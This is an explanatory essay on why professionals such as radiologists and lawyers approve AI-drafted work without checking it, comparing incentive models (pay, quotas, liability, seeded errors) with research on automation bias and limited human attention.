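# Why professionals rubber-stamp AI output: institutional incentives or limits of human attention

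## What rubber-stamping is, and the competing explanations of it

Hospitals, law firms and government offices increasingly let an AI system produce a first answer and ask a trained person to approve it. The reviewer is supposed to catch the system's mistakes but often doesn't. This failure is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without the examination that approval implies. There are two main explanations. One is that institutions give reviewers too little time, pay them by volume and leave them little to gain from finding an error. The other is that human attention fails at this kind of checking, whatever the pay or staffing.

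Commercial software can now draft a radiologist's entire report on a scan, but it is still new. a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that its drafting tool for CT scans had been certified in the European Union, though the tool is not cleared in the United States. Aidoc (2026), another medical AI company, reported in June that US regulators had given its chest X-ray drafter a designation meant to speed such products to market, which is not the same as clearance. Both companies say the radiologist keeps the final decision. When the radiologist signs the draft, it becomes the final report. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* describes that report as the definitive documentation of the examination. The College wants the report proofread, and it also accepts a signature made with a physical rubber stamp, where local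 rules allow one and access to the stamp is secure.

An older setting, in which a trainee doctor writes the draft, shows more clearly what the signature should mean. Under the billing rules in CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for a trainee's reading of a scan only if the supervising physician states that he or she personally reviewed both the image and the reading. A countersignature alone is not enough. The same principle applies to drafts written by software, and so does the difficulty of enforcing it. UTHealth's *Teaching Physician Attestations* offers doctors a one-sentence sample declaring that they have personally reviewed the scan, which they could paste without opening the scan.

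To check an AI draft properly, a radiologist would have to read the whole scan as if no draft existed, compare it with earlier scans, and only then look through the draft for wrong or missing findings. This saves typing but not much of the time spent examining the scan. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether every mark is real.

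When a lawyer files an AI-drafted brief in a US federal court, her signature certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes the legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. She can confirm in minutes that the cited cases exist, but checking that each one supports the sentence it follows, that no later court has overruled it, and that the draft hasn't omitted a contrary case means redoing much of the research. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' duties when they use AI, lists what she may do when checking takes that much work: decline the task, drop the tool, confine it to parts she can check, redo the work in full, or check what she can, accept the risk on the rest and certify. She may not skip the review altogether. Partial checking is the uncomfortable option because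 her signature doesn't show the court how much she checked.

The effort saved by checking work instead of doing it varies greatly between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool whose output is fully reviewed pays for itself when checking takes much less effort than producing, as when software copies fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Reading a scan and arguing a motion mostly take nearly as much effort to check as to do.

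Rubber-stamping means approving output without properly checking it, whether or not the output is correct. A radiologist who signs a draft report unread has rubber-stamped it even if the draft is right, but studying the scan for ten minutes and still missing a nodule is not rubber-stamping. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer checked. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires users to be able to read the images without the software and to judge its output, and it suggests that practices may track how often those users override it. But a reviewer who is able to check may not do so, and even careful reviewers should rarely override a good AI. Researchers therefore mostly count misses, meaning the share of the AI's errors that get past the reviewer, though it is harder to work out why those errors got past.

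### Errors that come with automation

Psychologists had terms for this long before current AI systems, mostly from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a nodule that the AI draft leaves out. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence, as when a radiologist reports a bleed that the draft mentions but the images don't show.

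Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events, while students with it missed 2.44. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always right. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. Computer alerts had similarly mixed effects in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

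A related term, complacency, means reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring for the person's attention. Complacency therefore depends on workload as well as psychology.

### Quotas, pay and liability

Throughput is the simplest of the three institutional pressures. A department expects a certain number of scans per shift, or a report within a certain time. Aidoc cites a study by the Neiman Health Policy Institute in which turnaround times for reading outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Vendors of drafting software use such delays as a selling point, promising to save radiologists time. The employer decides whether radiologists spend any time saved checking drafts or reading more scans.

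Another incentive is payment by volume. US radiology usually measures volume in relative value units, which Medicare's fee schedule assigns to each type of service, and many practices count a radiologist's units when setting pay or bonuses. A given type of scan earns the same number of units whether the radiologist reads it in three minutes or ten, so every extra minute of checking takes time from the next scan.

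A flat fee has the same effect on a lawyer, but hourly billing does not obviously do so. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, requires lawyers who charge by the hour to bill for their actual time, as LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* notes. If AI cuts ten hours of drafting to two, the lawyer loses eight billable hours, and one honest way to recover some of them is to check the draft carefully. So if pay drives rubber-stamping, hourly lawyers should do less of it than flat-fee lawyers, at least where clients will pay for the checking. Firms also can't freely choose between the two arrangements. In *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, Josten (2025) complains that the opinion also puts potentially troubling limits on the alternative to hourly fees.

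Of the pressures on doctors, liability has the least clear effect. AJMC (2026) reports that legal responsibility for AI-assisted readings still rests largely with physicians, and that software companies have little exposure. This ought to make doctors check the AI's output. But Grayson Baird, a Brown University researcher who studies radiologists' liability, says in Penn State's account of the research that radiologists who disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong will have to answer for that disagreement, which gives them a reason to go along with the AI. Reading each scan twice might reduce both the legal risk and the bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but it may take longer, which would make the quota harder to meet.

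*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice suits and lost reputation would be worse for them than the work of checking. Its evidence is that courts have punished lawyers over invented citations and demanded certificates about AI use. This shows that lawyers face penalties, but not how many of them check briefs as a result.

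### Telling the causes apart

The incentive account is the view that reviewers could find most AI errors if they looked, but pay, quotas and liability make checking not worthwhile for them. If so, more time, pay for accuracy, or a stiffer penalty for approving things unexamined should cut misses a lot. However, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate.

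According to the attention account, reviewers miss AI errors because human attention fails in such tasks, whatever the pay or staffing. Improving pay or staffing should then help only a little, and a good share of the errors would still get past reviewers who have ample time and strong reasons to care. Few people would argue that either account is the whole explanation, and the useful disagreement is about how much each explains.

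Researchers can estimate how much rubber-stamping is due to institutions by comparing two miss rates. The first is the share of AI errors that reviewers miss in ordinary work. The second, the residual miss rate, is the share that similar reviewers miss on similar cases when they have ample time and strong reason to be accurate. The difference between the two is the institution's share, because changing the working conditions removed those misses, while the remaining misses need another explanation.

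As an invented example, suppose radiologists miss 40% of an AI's errors in ordinary work and 25% under the best conditions. The institution accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that the same radiologists get 10% of the same cases wrong when they read them without the AI, still under the best conditions. Of the remaining 25 points, 10 are then cases they would have got wrong by themselves, and 15 are errors they make only when the AI misleads them. A hospital with these figures could remove three-eighths of its misses, but no more, by spending on time, pay and staff.

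The cause of rubber-stamping also matters inside the companies that build AI, where staff review the work of AI agents. A reviewer may skim a code change because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes, reading it properly takes far more effort than clicking approve. If the institution causes most of the missed errors, the company can improve oversight with more time, pay and staff. If not, it needs safeguards that work even when the reviewer notices nothing.

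In practice, the two rates usually come from different people, different cases and different AI systems, because hospitals rarely learn of all the errors they missed and readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on them.

The causes also interact, a problem that better data would not remove. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Those are lapses of attention, but the employer sets the workload and the length of the shift. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time and productivity targets lead people to accept output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, and that people who have come to rely on a system get worse at spotting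 even its obvious errors. If he is right, a radiologist who has spent two years under a quota may keep missing errors for a while after the quota is lifted. An experiment that gave her a quiet afternoon and a bonus would then understate how much the institution had contributed to those errors.

In the invented hospital, better working conditions alone cut misses from 40% to 25%. Suppose that a clearer display of the evidence, with the quotas left in place, would cut them from 40% to 20%, and that both remedies together would cut them to 15%. The separate reductions add up to 35 points, but the combined reduction is only 25, because either remedy would have prevented some of the same misses. The quota therefore accounts for 15 points if the hospital deals with it first, but only 5 if the hospital deals with the display first. The separate reductions can also add up to less than the combined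 one, as when extra time doesn't help until the display gives the reader something to find.

A clean residual of 25% would not prove the attention account either, since at least two other things could produce it. One is a false belief about the AI. A reviewer who thinks the system errs once in a thousand cases, when it errs once in twenty, may sensibly check very little. She needs to know the real error rate, and there is nothing wrong with her attention or, perhaps, her pay. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, which fits the incentive account. They were also less likely to correct one if they viewed AI more favourably, which seems closer to the belief explanation.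 Skitka's students are a reason not to rely too heavily on that explanation, however. They underrated their aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, and still followed it into error.

The other possibility is an error that an attentive expert could not see. An early tumour may leave no trace on the image that a human eye can detect, or an AI summary of a patient's history may omit a page that the reviewer never receives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and what the overseer can do about them. It also warns against making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. In the invented example, the invisible tumour is among the 10 points that readers miss without any AI, along with ordinary human slips. The missing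 page is among the 15 points that arise only when the AI is present, because a doctor working without the AI would have read the record itself. The numbers alone are not enough to tell that error apart from inattention.

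## The incentive account: when accepting AI output pays better than checking it

According to the incentive account, a reviewer can know exactly how often the AI errs, want to be right, and still be best off approving its output without checking it. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of when this happens. The models can't establish that real reviewers behave this way, but they turn a vague complaint about bad incentives into claims about particular quantities, some of which an employer controls.

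### When a rational reviewer accepts

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a reviewer who sees the AI's answer to a case and the chance that it is right. She can accept the answer, or set it aside and solve the case herself. Five quantities matter:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that she is right if she solves the case herself.
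- γ (gamma) is what she gains when the final answer is right.
- β (beta) is what she loses when it is wrong.
- λ (lambda) is the effort cost, meaning what solving the case costs her in time and mental work.

On average, accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β to her, and solving is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. Setting the first at least equal to the second and rearranging gives the acceptance rule:

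P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If solving the problem herself took no effort, she would rely on whichever was more accurate, herself or the AI. Because it takes effort λ, she accepts the AI's answer even when the AI is less accurate than she is, provided the gap is no more than λ/(γ + β), her effort as a fraction of what she has at stake.

Suppose λ is 1, γ + β is 20, and she is right 95% of the time. The bar is then 1/20, or five percentage points, below her own accuracy, so she accepts any AI that is right at least 90% of the time. If the AI is right 92% of the time, solving every case herself would give three more right answers per hundred. That gain is worth 0.6 per case, which is less than λ, so she accepts the AI's answers, and eight in a hundred are wrong instead of five. Raising γ + β from 20 to 100 would raise the bar to 94%.

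Holstein and colleagues call this a structural misalignment, but the rule alone doesn't establish one. If the reviewer's stakes were the same as everyone else's, she would be right to accept a slightly worse answer to save a lot of work. The misalignment arises when she bears only part of the harm. Suppose a wrong answer causes the patient and the hospital a combined loss of 200. From their point of view the bar should be 94.5%, so when the AI's accuracy is between 90% and 94.5%, she accepts answers that they would pay her to work out herself. The incentive account blames the institution for that gap.

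An employer could close it with a bonus of λ/P_H, about 1.05 here, for each case she solves correctly herself. But Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that λ and P_H are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks. In their experiment, some participants collected a flat bonus by choosing to "solve" a case and then copying the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in fields such as medical diagnosis and legal review, where heavy caseloads keep λ high.

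A heavier caseload can make accepting AI output more attractive than checking it, even if pay doesn't change. In the queueing model of *Queue &amp; AI* (2026), a reviewer sees an indication of how risky each draft is and decides how carefully to check it. Below a certain level of risk, her best choice is not to check at all. A longer queue makes her time more valuable, which raises that threshold and reduces the effort she puts into drafts above it. So if the AI starts to produce more high-risk drafts, the queue grows and she accepts more of the medium-risk ones without reading them.

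### Checking the answer instead of starting again

Most reviewers look over the AI's answer rather than accepting it blindly or starting from scratch. The acceptance rule doesn't account for this, or for a radiologist who glances at the scan, forms a rough view and combines it with the AI's draft. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who combines their own view with the AI's, perhaps imperfectly. In their model, the AI's value depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knew.

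Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, allow for degrees of checking. Their worker hands the task to the AI, chooses how much effort s to spend on checking, and catches an error with probability φ(s). If she catches one, she redoes the task herself. Her net gain from checking is

(AI's error rate) × (her stakes × her own accuracy − cost of redoing the task) × φ(s) − cost of the check

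With the earlier numbers, the second bracket is 20 × 0.95 − 1, or 18. A check that caught every error would be worth 1.8 per case if the AI erred in 10% of cases, and 0.18 if it erred in 1%. If the check took 0.5 units of effort, half of what solving the case takes, she would check only the worse AI's output. Letting reviewers check cases instead of redoing them reduces the effort of scrutiny, but with an accurate enough AI, even checking isn't worth their time.

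A small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch abruptly from doing the whole task herself to handing it over unchecked. If she is a poor checker, her employer may end up with worse work than before it had the AI. Huang and colleagues get this result even for a worker with no bias or false beliefs. If she overestimates the AI, the over-delegation gets worse.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's chest X-ray readings, though only to illustrate how the fitting is done. With the AI's output available, the clinician took about a third less time per case, and by the model's estimate spent nearly all of the remaining time checking. That checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The 9% is weak evidence because it rests on a net difference of one case. The clinician with AI got 15 of 38 cases right against the AI's 14, where a case counted as right only if all 14 findings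 matched the experts'. If the figure held up, it would count against the incentive account, because it would mean that this clinician did not lack effort.

### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

The reviewer's expected gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so an employer who wants her to keep checking as the AI improves has to make each caught error worth more to her. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may sensibly respond by delaying a better AI, by dropping the reviewer and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people attentive. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that an employer who wants effort from the human may invest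 less in the AI's reliability.

Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, the AI errs with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can see whether outputs are right, but not her effort.

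The simplest case has q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so that half effort catches half the errors, and each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct output. The reviewer then maximises

R × (1 − p + p·e) − e²/2

The reviewer raises her effort e until its marginal cost, e, equals its marginal benefit, R·p, where R is her reward for each correct final output and p is the AI's error rate. To keep her effort at 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI errs once in ten outputs and 50 when it errs once in a hundred. Almost all of that money rewards her for outputs the AI got right by itself. At p = 0.01, she collects an average of 49.75 per output for effort that costs her 0.125.

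Under linear pay, each correct output adds a fixed amount to a worker's pay. Yin and colleagues prove that sustaining a given effort under this scheme requires expected pay of at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort. The pay needed therefore grows without limit as p approaches zero, which they call incentive collapse. Random spot checks don't prevent this, because a randomly chosen output is almost always right when p is small.

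A second theorem covers any pay that depends only on accuracy and never falls when another output turns out right, including bonuses for hitting a target. Expected pay still grows without limit as the error rate p falls, but for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk the lower bound is C·log(1/p). This result is much weaker in practice, since when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bound under linear pay rises tenfold while the general bound only doubles.

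The proof also requires a single pay rule to keep the reviewer working at every error rate. An employer who knows the current error rate can do better by adjusting the rule to it. In the same example with p = 0.01, suppose the employer pays about 82 for a batch of 100 outputs if all are right, and nothing otherwise. This also holds effort at 0.5, but expected pay is about 0.50 per output instead of 49.75. The job is unattractive because the reviewer loses the whole bonus about four times in ten, and the employer has to find out whether all 100 outputs were right. Still, incentive collapse comes partly from crude pay schemes and not only from rare errors.

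Predictable errors also lower the reward needed to motivate checking, and Wharton recommends AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. Suppose a 99% accurate AI makes all its errors in a tenth of its outputs, and the reviewer knows which tenth. The error rate there is 10%, so a reward of 5 on those outputs motivates checking as much as a reward of 50 across all outputs. This only works if reviewers judge the AI's ability correctly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how misjudging it distorts where they put their effort.

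### Planting errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus b for each one she corrects. In the worked example, if a fraction ρ of outputs carry seeded errors, she chooses effort e = ρ·b, which does not depend on p. Seeding 5% of outputs and paying a bonus of 10 keeps her effort at 0.5 however good the AI becomes. The bonuses cost 0.25 per output on average.

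Seeded errors work because the reviewer can't tell which outputs the employer has tampered with. If she can, she will check those and accept the rest unchecked. Her effort also depends on how likely she thinks a seeded error is. If she puts the chance at only 1% for a particular output, her effort on it falls to 0.1. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and someone later corrected, since these look exactly like its other mistakes. Invented mistakes are easier to produce in bulk, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. That matters less in work like proofreading, where mistakes are hard to find but quick to fix, because even a slightly artificial mistake still makes the reviewer read the text.

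In a data-labelling firm a missed seeded error does no damage, but a hospital would be planting false findings in draft reports about real patients. At an effort of 0.5, reviewers would miss half of the seeded errors, leaving them in 2.5% of all drafts. If the AI errs once in a hundred outputs, that is about five times the number of real errors they would miss. Someone would have to withdraw each report with a missed seeded error before a doctor acted on it.

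### Fines, and who can pay them

Yin and colleagues assume that pay never falls below zero, so their theorems don't cover the lawsuits, sanctions and lost reputation that professionals also face. The worked example extends easily to these penalties. Suppose the reviewer gets a fixed salary and pays a fine F for every error she misses. Her expected fine is F·p·(1 − e), so the marginal benefit of effort is F·p. Its marginal cost is e, so she chooses e = F·p.

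To hold effort at 0.5, the fine F must be 0.5/p, the same as the reward. But the expected fine, F·p·(1 − e), is 0.25 at every error rate, because F rises in inverse proportion to p. A salary of 0.375 covers both the expected fine and her effort.

| AI error rate (p) | Reward needed per correct output | Expected pay under that reward | Fine needed per missed error | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
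| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 500 | 0.25 |

A reward of 50 for each correct output is the same as a salary of 50 with a fine of 50 for each wrong one. Cutting the salary to 0.375 while keeping the fine leaves the reviewer's effort unchanged. Incentive collapse under linear pay therefore comes from the ban on negative pay. If reviewers could pay any fine, keeping them vigilant would stay cheap.

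Fines can't rise without limit. If they are capped at 20, effort can reach 0.5 at an error rate of 10%, but no more than 0.2 at 1% and 0.02 at 0.1%. Bankruptcy also acts as a cap, since nobody can pay more than she has. Insurance weakens the incentive further. If an insurer covers 90% of the fine and charges every reviewer the same premium, the fine has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. A doctor whose malpractice insurer pays the award still bears any rise in premiums, the months of litigation and the damage to her reputation, which may make up most of the penalty for her. If fines rise enough to keep effort at 0.5 as errors become rarer, the expected fine stays at 0.25, but its variance rises roughly tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. This gives her good reason to want insurance.

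It may not be worth holding effort at 0.5, though. If a missed error does harm H, the effort that minimises the sum of expected harm and effort cost is H·p, up to the maximum of 1. A fine equal to the harm produces that effort, which should fall as the AI improves. At an error rate of 1%, half effort is worthwhile only if a missed error does harm of 50 or more. An overlooked cancer may well do that much harm, but a typo in a routine report won't. The complaint about incentives should be that reviewers bear less than the full harm of the errors they miss, not that they check less than they used to.

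Professionals may bear less than the full harm of their errors partly because many errors never come to light. If only half do, the fine for a discovered error has to be twice the harm. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reaches a similar condition for firms that sell AI-assisted expert work and pledge to pay the client if it fails. The pledge is a multiple of the client's loss, and it can distinguish firms with real human oversight from the rest only if that multiple times the chance of proving the failure is at least one. The multiple can't exceed what the firm can pay or what courts will enforce, whichever is lower. On Bauer's reading, US courts enforce only plain compensation, a multiple of one, which is too little unless every failure can be proved.

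Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also argues that the ceilings interact. In January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI, which cut what firms could pay. English courts can enforce a clause that awards more than compensation if it protects a legitimate interest, but they see no such interest if no firm can afford a credible pledge. In the model, if insurance is withdrawn deeply enough and for long enough, courts go back to enforcing only compensation, and continue to do so after cover returns. This is speculative, since Bauer calibrated the model instead of estimating it and knows of no court that has yet recognised human oversight capability as a legitimate interest. The argument also concerns contracts between firms, so it applies to the individual reviewer only through what her employer stands to lose.

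Bauer asks how large a penalty can be, while De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask who should pay it. In their model, a user can spend money to check an AI's recommendation before doing something that might harm third parties, but the check finds an unreliable recommendation only some of the time. If the user is liable for the harm, he has the right incentive to check, for the same reason that a fine equal to the harm gives the right effort. If the developer is liable instead, the user has less reason to check, but the developer has more reason to make the AI accurate. They conclude that making the user liable is worthwhile only if it gets him to check, and that the developer should be liable once the AI is accurate enough that society can do without the checking.

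Between those two situations is a range where a better AI leads people to stop checking even though checking is still worthwhile. Reputation helps somewhat, because a failure damages the decision-maker's name no matter who pays the claim. When the developer is liable, concern for his reputation sometimes even keeps the decision-maker from using the AI, because he foresees that he won't bother to check it and will be embarrassed if it fails.

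In the US, legal responsibility currently rests largely on physicians, which resembles the arrangement that gives them the right incentive to check AI output. But if insurance covers most of what a physician would owe, that incentive weakens, and patients are left without a vigilant reviewer while the developer has little to lose.

### Paying for speed

For a radiologist on volume-based pay, much of λ is the income she gives up on the next scan, so λ depends on how she is paid as well as on the task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard theory of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides her attention between tasks, and attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. If the employer can measure volume but not quality, paying by the piece raises volume at the expense of quality.

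Their clearest result is about a building contractor. The homeowner can see whether he finishes on time, but can't measure his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, because any bonus for speed would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time. The argument assumes that he will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't much mind how he divides it, which seems true of many doctors.

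If much of the cost of checking is income lost from other work, an employer can avoid incentive collapse by no longer paying for the work that competes with checking, rather than paying for vigilance at a price that rises as 1/p. Take the reviewer who accepts any AI that is at least 90% accurate, and suppose that 0.6 of her effort cost of 1 is lost income from the next case. On a fixed salary, λ falls to 0.4 and she accepts only AI that is at least 93% accurate. She would read fewer cases, and a strict quota would undo the benefit, since a salaried radiologist who must clear sixty scans a shift is still under pressure to hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom would also put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A hospital might have one radiologist clear the queue and another, on salary, do nothing but check.

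Employers may not want careful reviewers at that price. In Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a worker can make a high effort, which always produces good output, or a low effort, which produces it with probability q. The firm sees only the output, and can't pay less than zero. To get high effort it has to offer a wage for good output of at least

(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q)

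Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes careful work slightly easier and passable work much easier. This widens the gap in effort between the two, so employers must pay a higher wage to get careful work even though it has become easier.

Suppose q is 0.8, good output is worth 30 to the firm, and the worker could earn nothing elsewhere. High effort costs her 3 and low effort 2, so the firm must pay 5 to get high effort. It chooses to do so because it then makes 25, compared with 22 if it pays her just enough for low effort. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of high effort to 2.5 and the cost of low effort to 0.5. The wage needed for high effort doubles to 10, which would leave the firm with 20. Low effort would leave it with 23.5, so the firm switches to low effort. Its profit has fallen from 25 to 23.5, and the worker, who used to earn 2 more than her effort cost her, now only covers that cost.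 AI has made both worse off, which is one of the outcomes that Fahn and colleagues warn about.

If low effort means signing whatever the AI writes, then 1 − q is the AI's error rate, and the formula still contains 1/p. But rubber-stamping is now the firm's choice rather than a failure of supervision. The firm worked out what careful review would cost and designed the job without it, even if the job description calls for careful review.

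### What would refute the incentive account

The incentive account risks explaining every result, because a defender can attribute any missed error to low stakes or high effort cost. A fair test has to measure the effort cost separately. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time by herself and is truthfully told that the AI is right 92% of the time. Solving a case herself raises her accuracy by 3 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 when the stakes are 20 and 3 when they are 100, so she should accept the AI's answer only if her effort cost is at least that high. If she would willingly solve such cases for a payment of 1 each and still accepts the AI's answers when the stakes are 100, effort cost isn't the reason.

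The incentive account also attributes rubber-stamping entirely to a lack of effort. Evidence that reviewers looked carefully at the right part of the scan and still approved an incorrect draft would count heavily against it, because better incentives could add little to the effort they were already making.

People's accounts of their own habits offer some support for both incentives and limited attention as explanations. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. That is close to the acceptance rule. But some lapses went unnoticed. One participant realised how little they had been checking only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". People who haven't noticed that they have stopped checking aren't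 weighing the effort of a check against its benefit, although they may have drifted into the habit because checking was so rarely worth it.

Seeded errors alone would not settle the matter, because planting them gives reviewers a reason to look but also makes errors more common, and people may find common errors more easily whatever their pay. An experiment would have to plant the same number of errors with and without a bonus for catching them. A sharper test uses the result that effort equals F·p. If the AI's error rate, p, falls to a tenth and the penalty for each missed error, F, rises tenfold, their product stays the same, so reviewers who know both figures should catch the same share of errors. If they catch a smaller share, the rarity of the errors is lowering detection in a way that the penalty can't offset.

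## The attention account: limits said to persist whatever the pay

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even if the penalties for missing them rise to match. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events, and experiments since the 1990s suggest that reliable machines make them worse at it. Defenders of the attention account attribute this to a limit of the human mind. Most of the findings are solid, but many are also consistent with people choosing to look less.

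### How a reliable system draws attention away

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the account its standard form in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Until then, researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both come from how people divide their attention.

In rough outline, their model starts with a person who has some tendency towards complacency, which depends on her attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent the system is. She also has manual work, which suffers at once if she neglects it. The automated system usually doesn't, so she pays less attention to the evidence behind its output. She may look at the evidence less often, or look at it and take little in. Because the system is usually right, nothing bad happens, and she learns that checking less is safe. The cycle breaks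 when a failure has consequences she notices, and she then watches more closely for a time. Until then she is exposed to both omission and commission errors.

Some of the evidence came from Parasuraman's own laboratory. In 1993 he, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight while an automated system watched the engine gauges. People whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, the difference disappeared.

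Pilots and air traffic controllers also missed failures in such simulations, and simple practice didn't solve the problem. This makes sense if the cause is competition between tasks, since knowing more about engines doesn't let anyone watch two things at once. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a failure, though experts may still miss fewer than novices do.

Parasuraman and Manzey went further and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka tested this in a second experiment for NASA, with 144 students working alone or in pairs on a similar simulated flight. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference to their errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or giving students a partner to help watch made no reliable difference either. But explaining the two kinds of automation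 error and how to avoid them cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It had no effect on omission errors.

Training therefore didn't eliminate the bias, but an employer would welcome a one-third reduction. The two kinds of error may differ because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, while a missing one gives her no cue. A radiologist can check each finding that an AI draft mentions, but to catch one it omits she has to search the whole scan.

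### Why Skitka's students looked away

In Skitka's first experiment, students with an automated aid often missed events it failed to announce and followed most of its wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Throughout the flight, the students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

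The students underrated the aid, so blind trust doesn't easily explain their errors, but differences in belief may explain why some students erred more than others. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for wrong instructions followed. Skitka also writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable erred least, which she finds puzzling. If its labels are right, her table of correlations shows the opposite: students who thought the aid had given more bad instructions followed fewer of them.

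It is also unclear where the students' attention went. If the aid had freed them to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't reliably do so. They found the session just as hard as the students without the aid did. The improvement may have been too small to detect, or the students may have paid less attention to the task overall.

The students received course credit, and nothing in the description suggests that accuracy earned them more. Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the unaided students had the same stakes and missed only 3% of the same events. But the aid also changed what a student stood to gain by watching the gauges, so rival explanations are still possible.

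### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, describes his experiments, in which people watched a pointer move round a clock face in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detection the longer people watch for rare events is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the loss usually came in the first 15 minutes.

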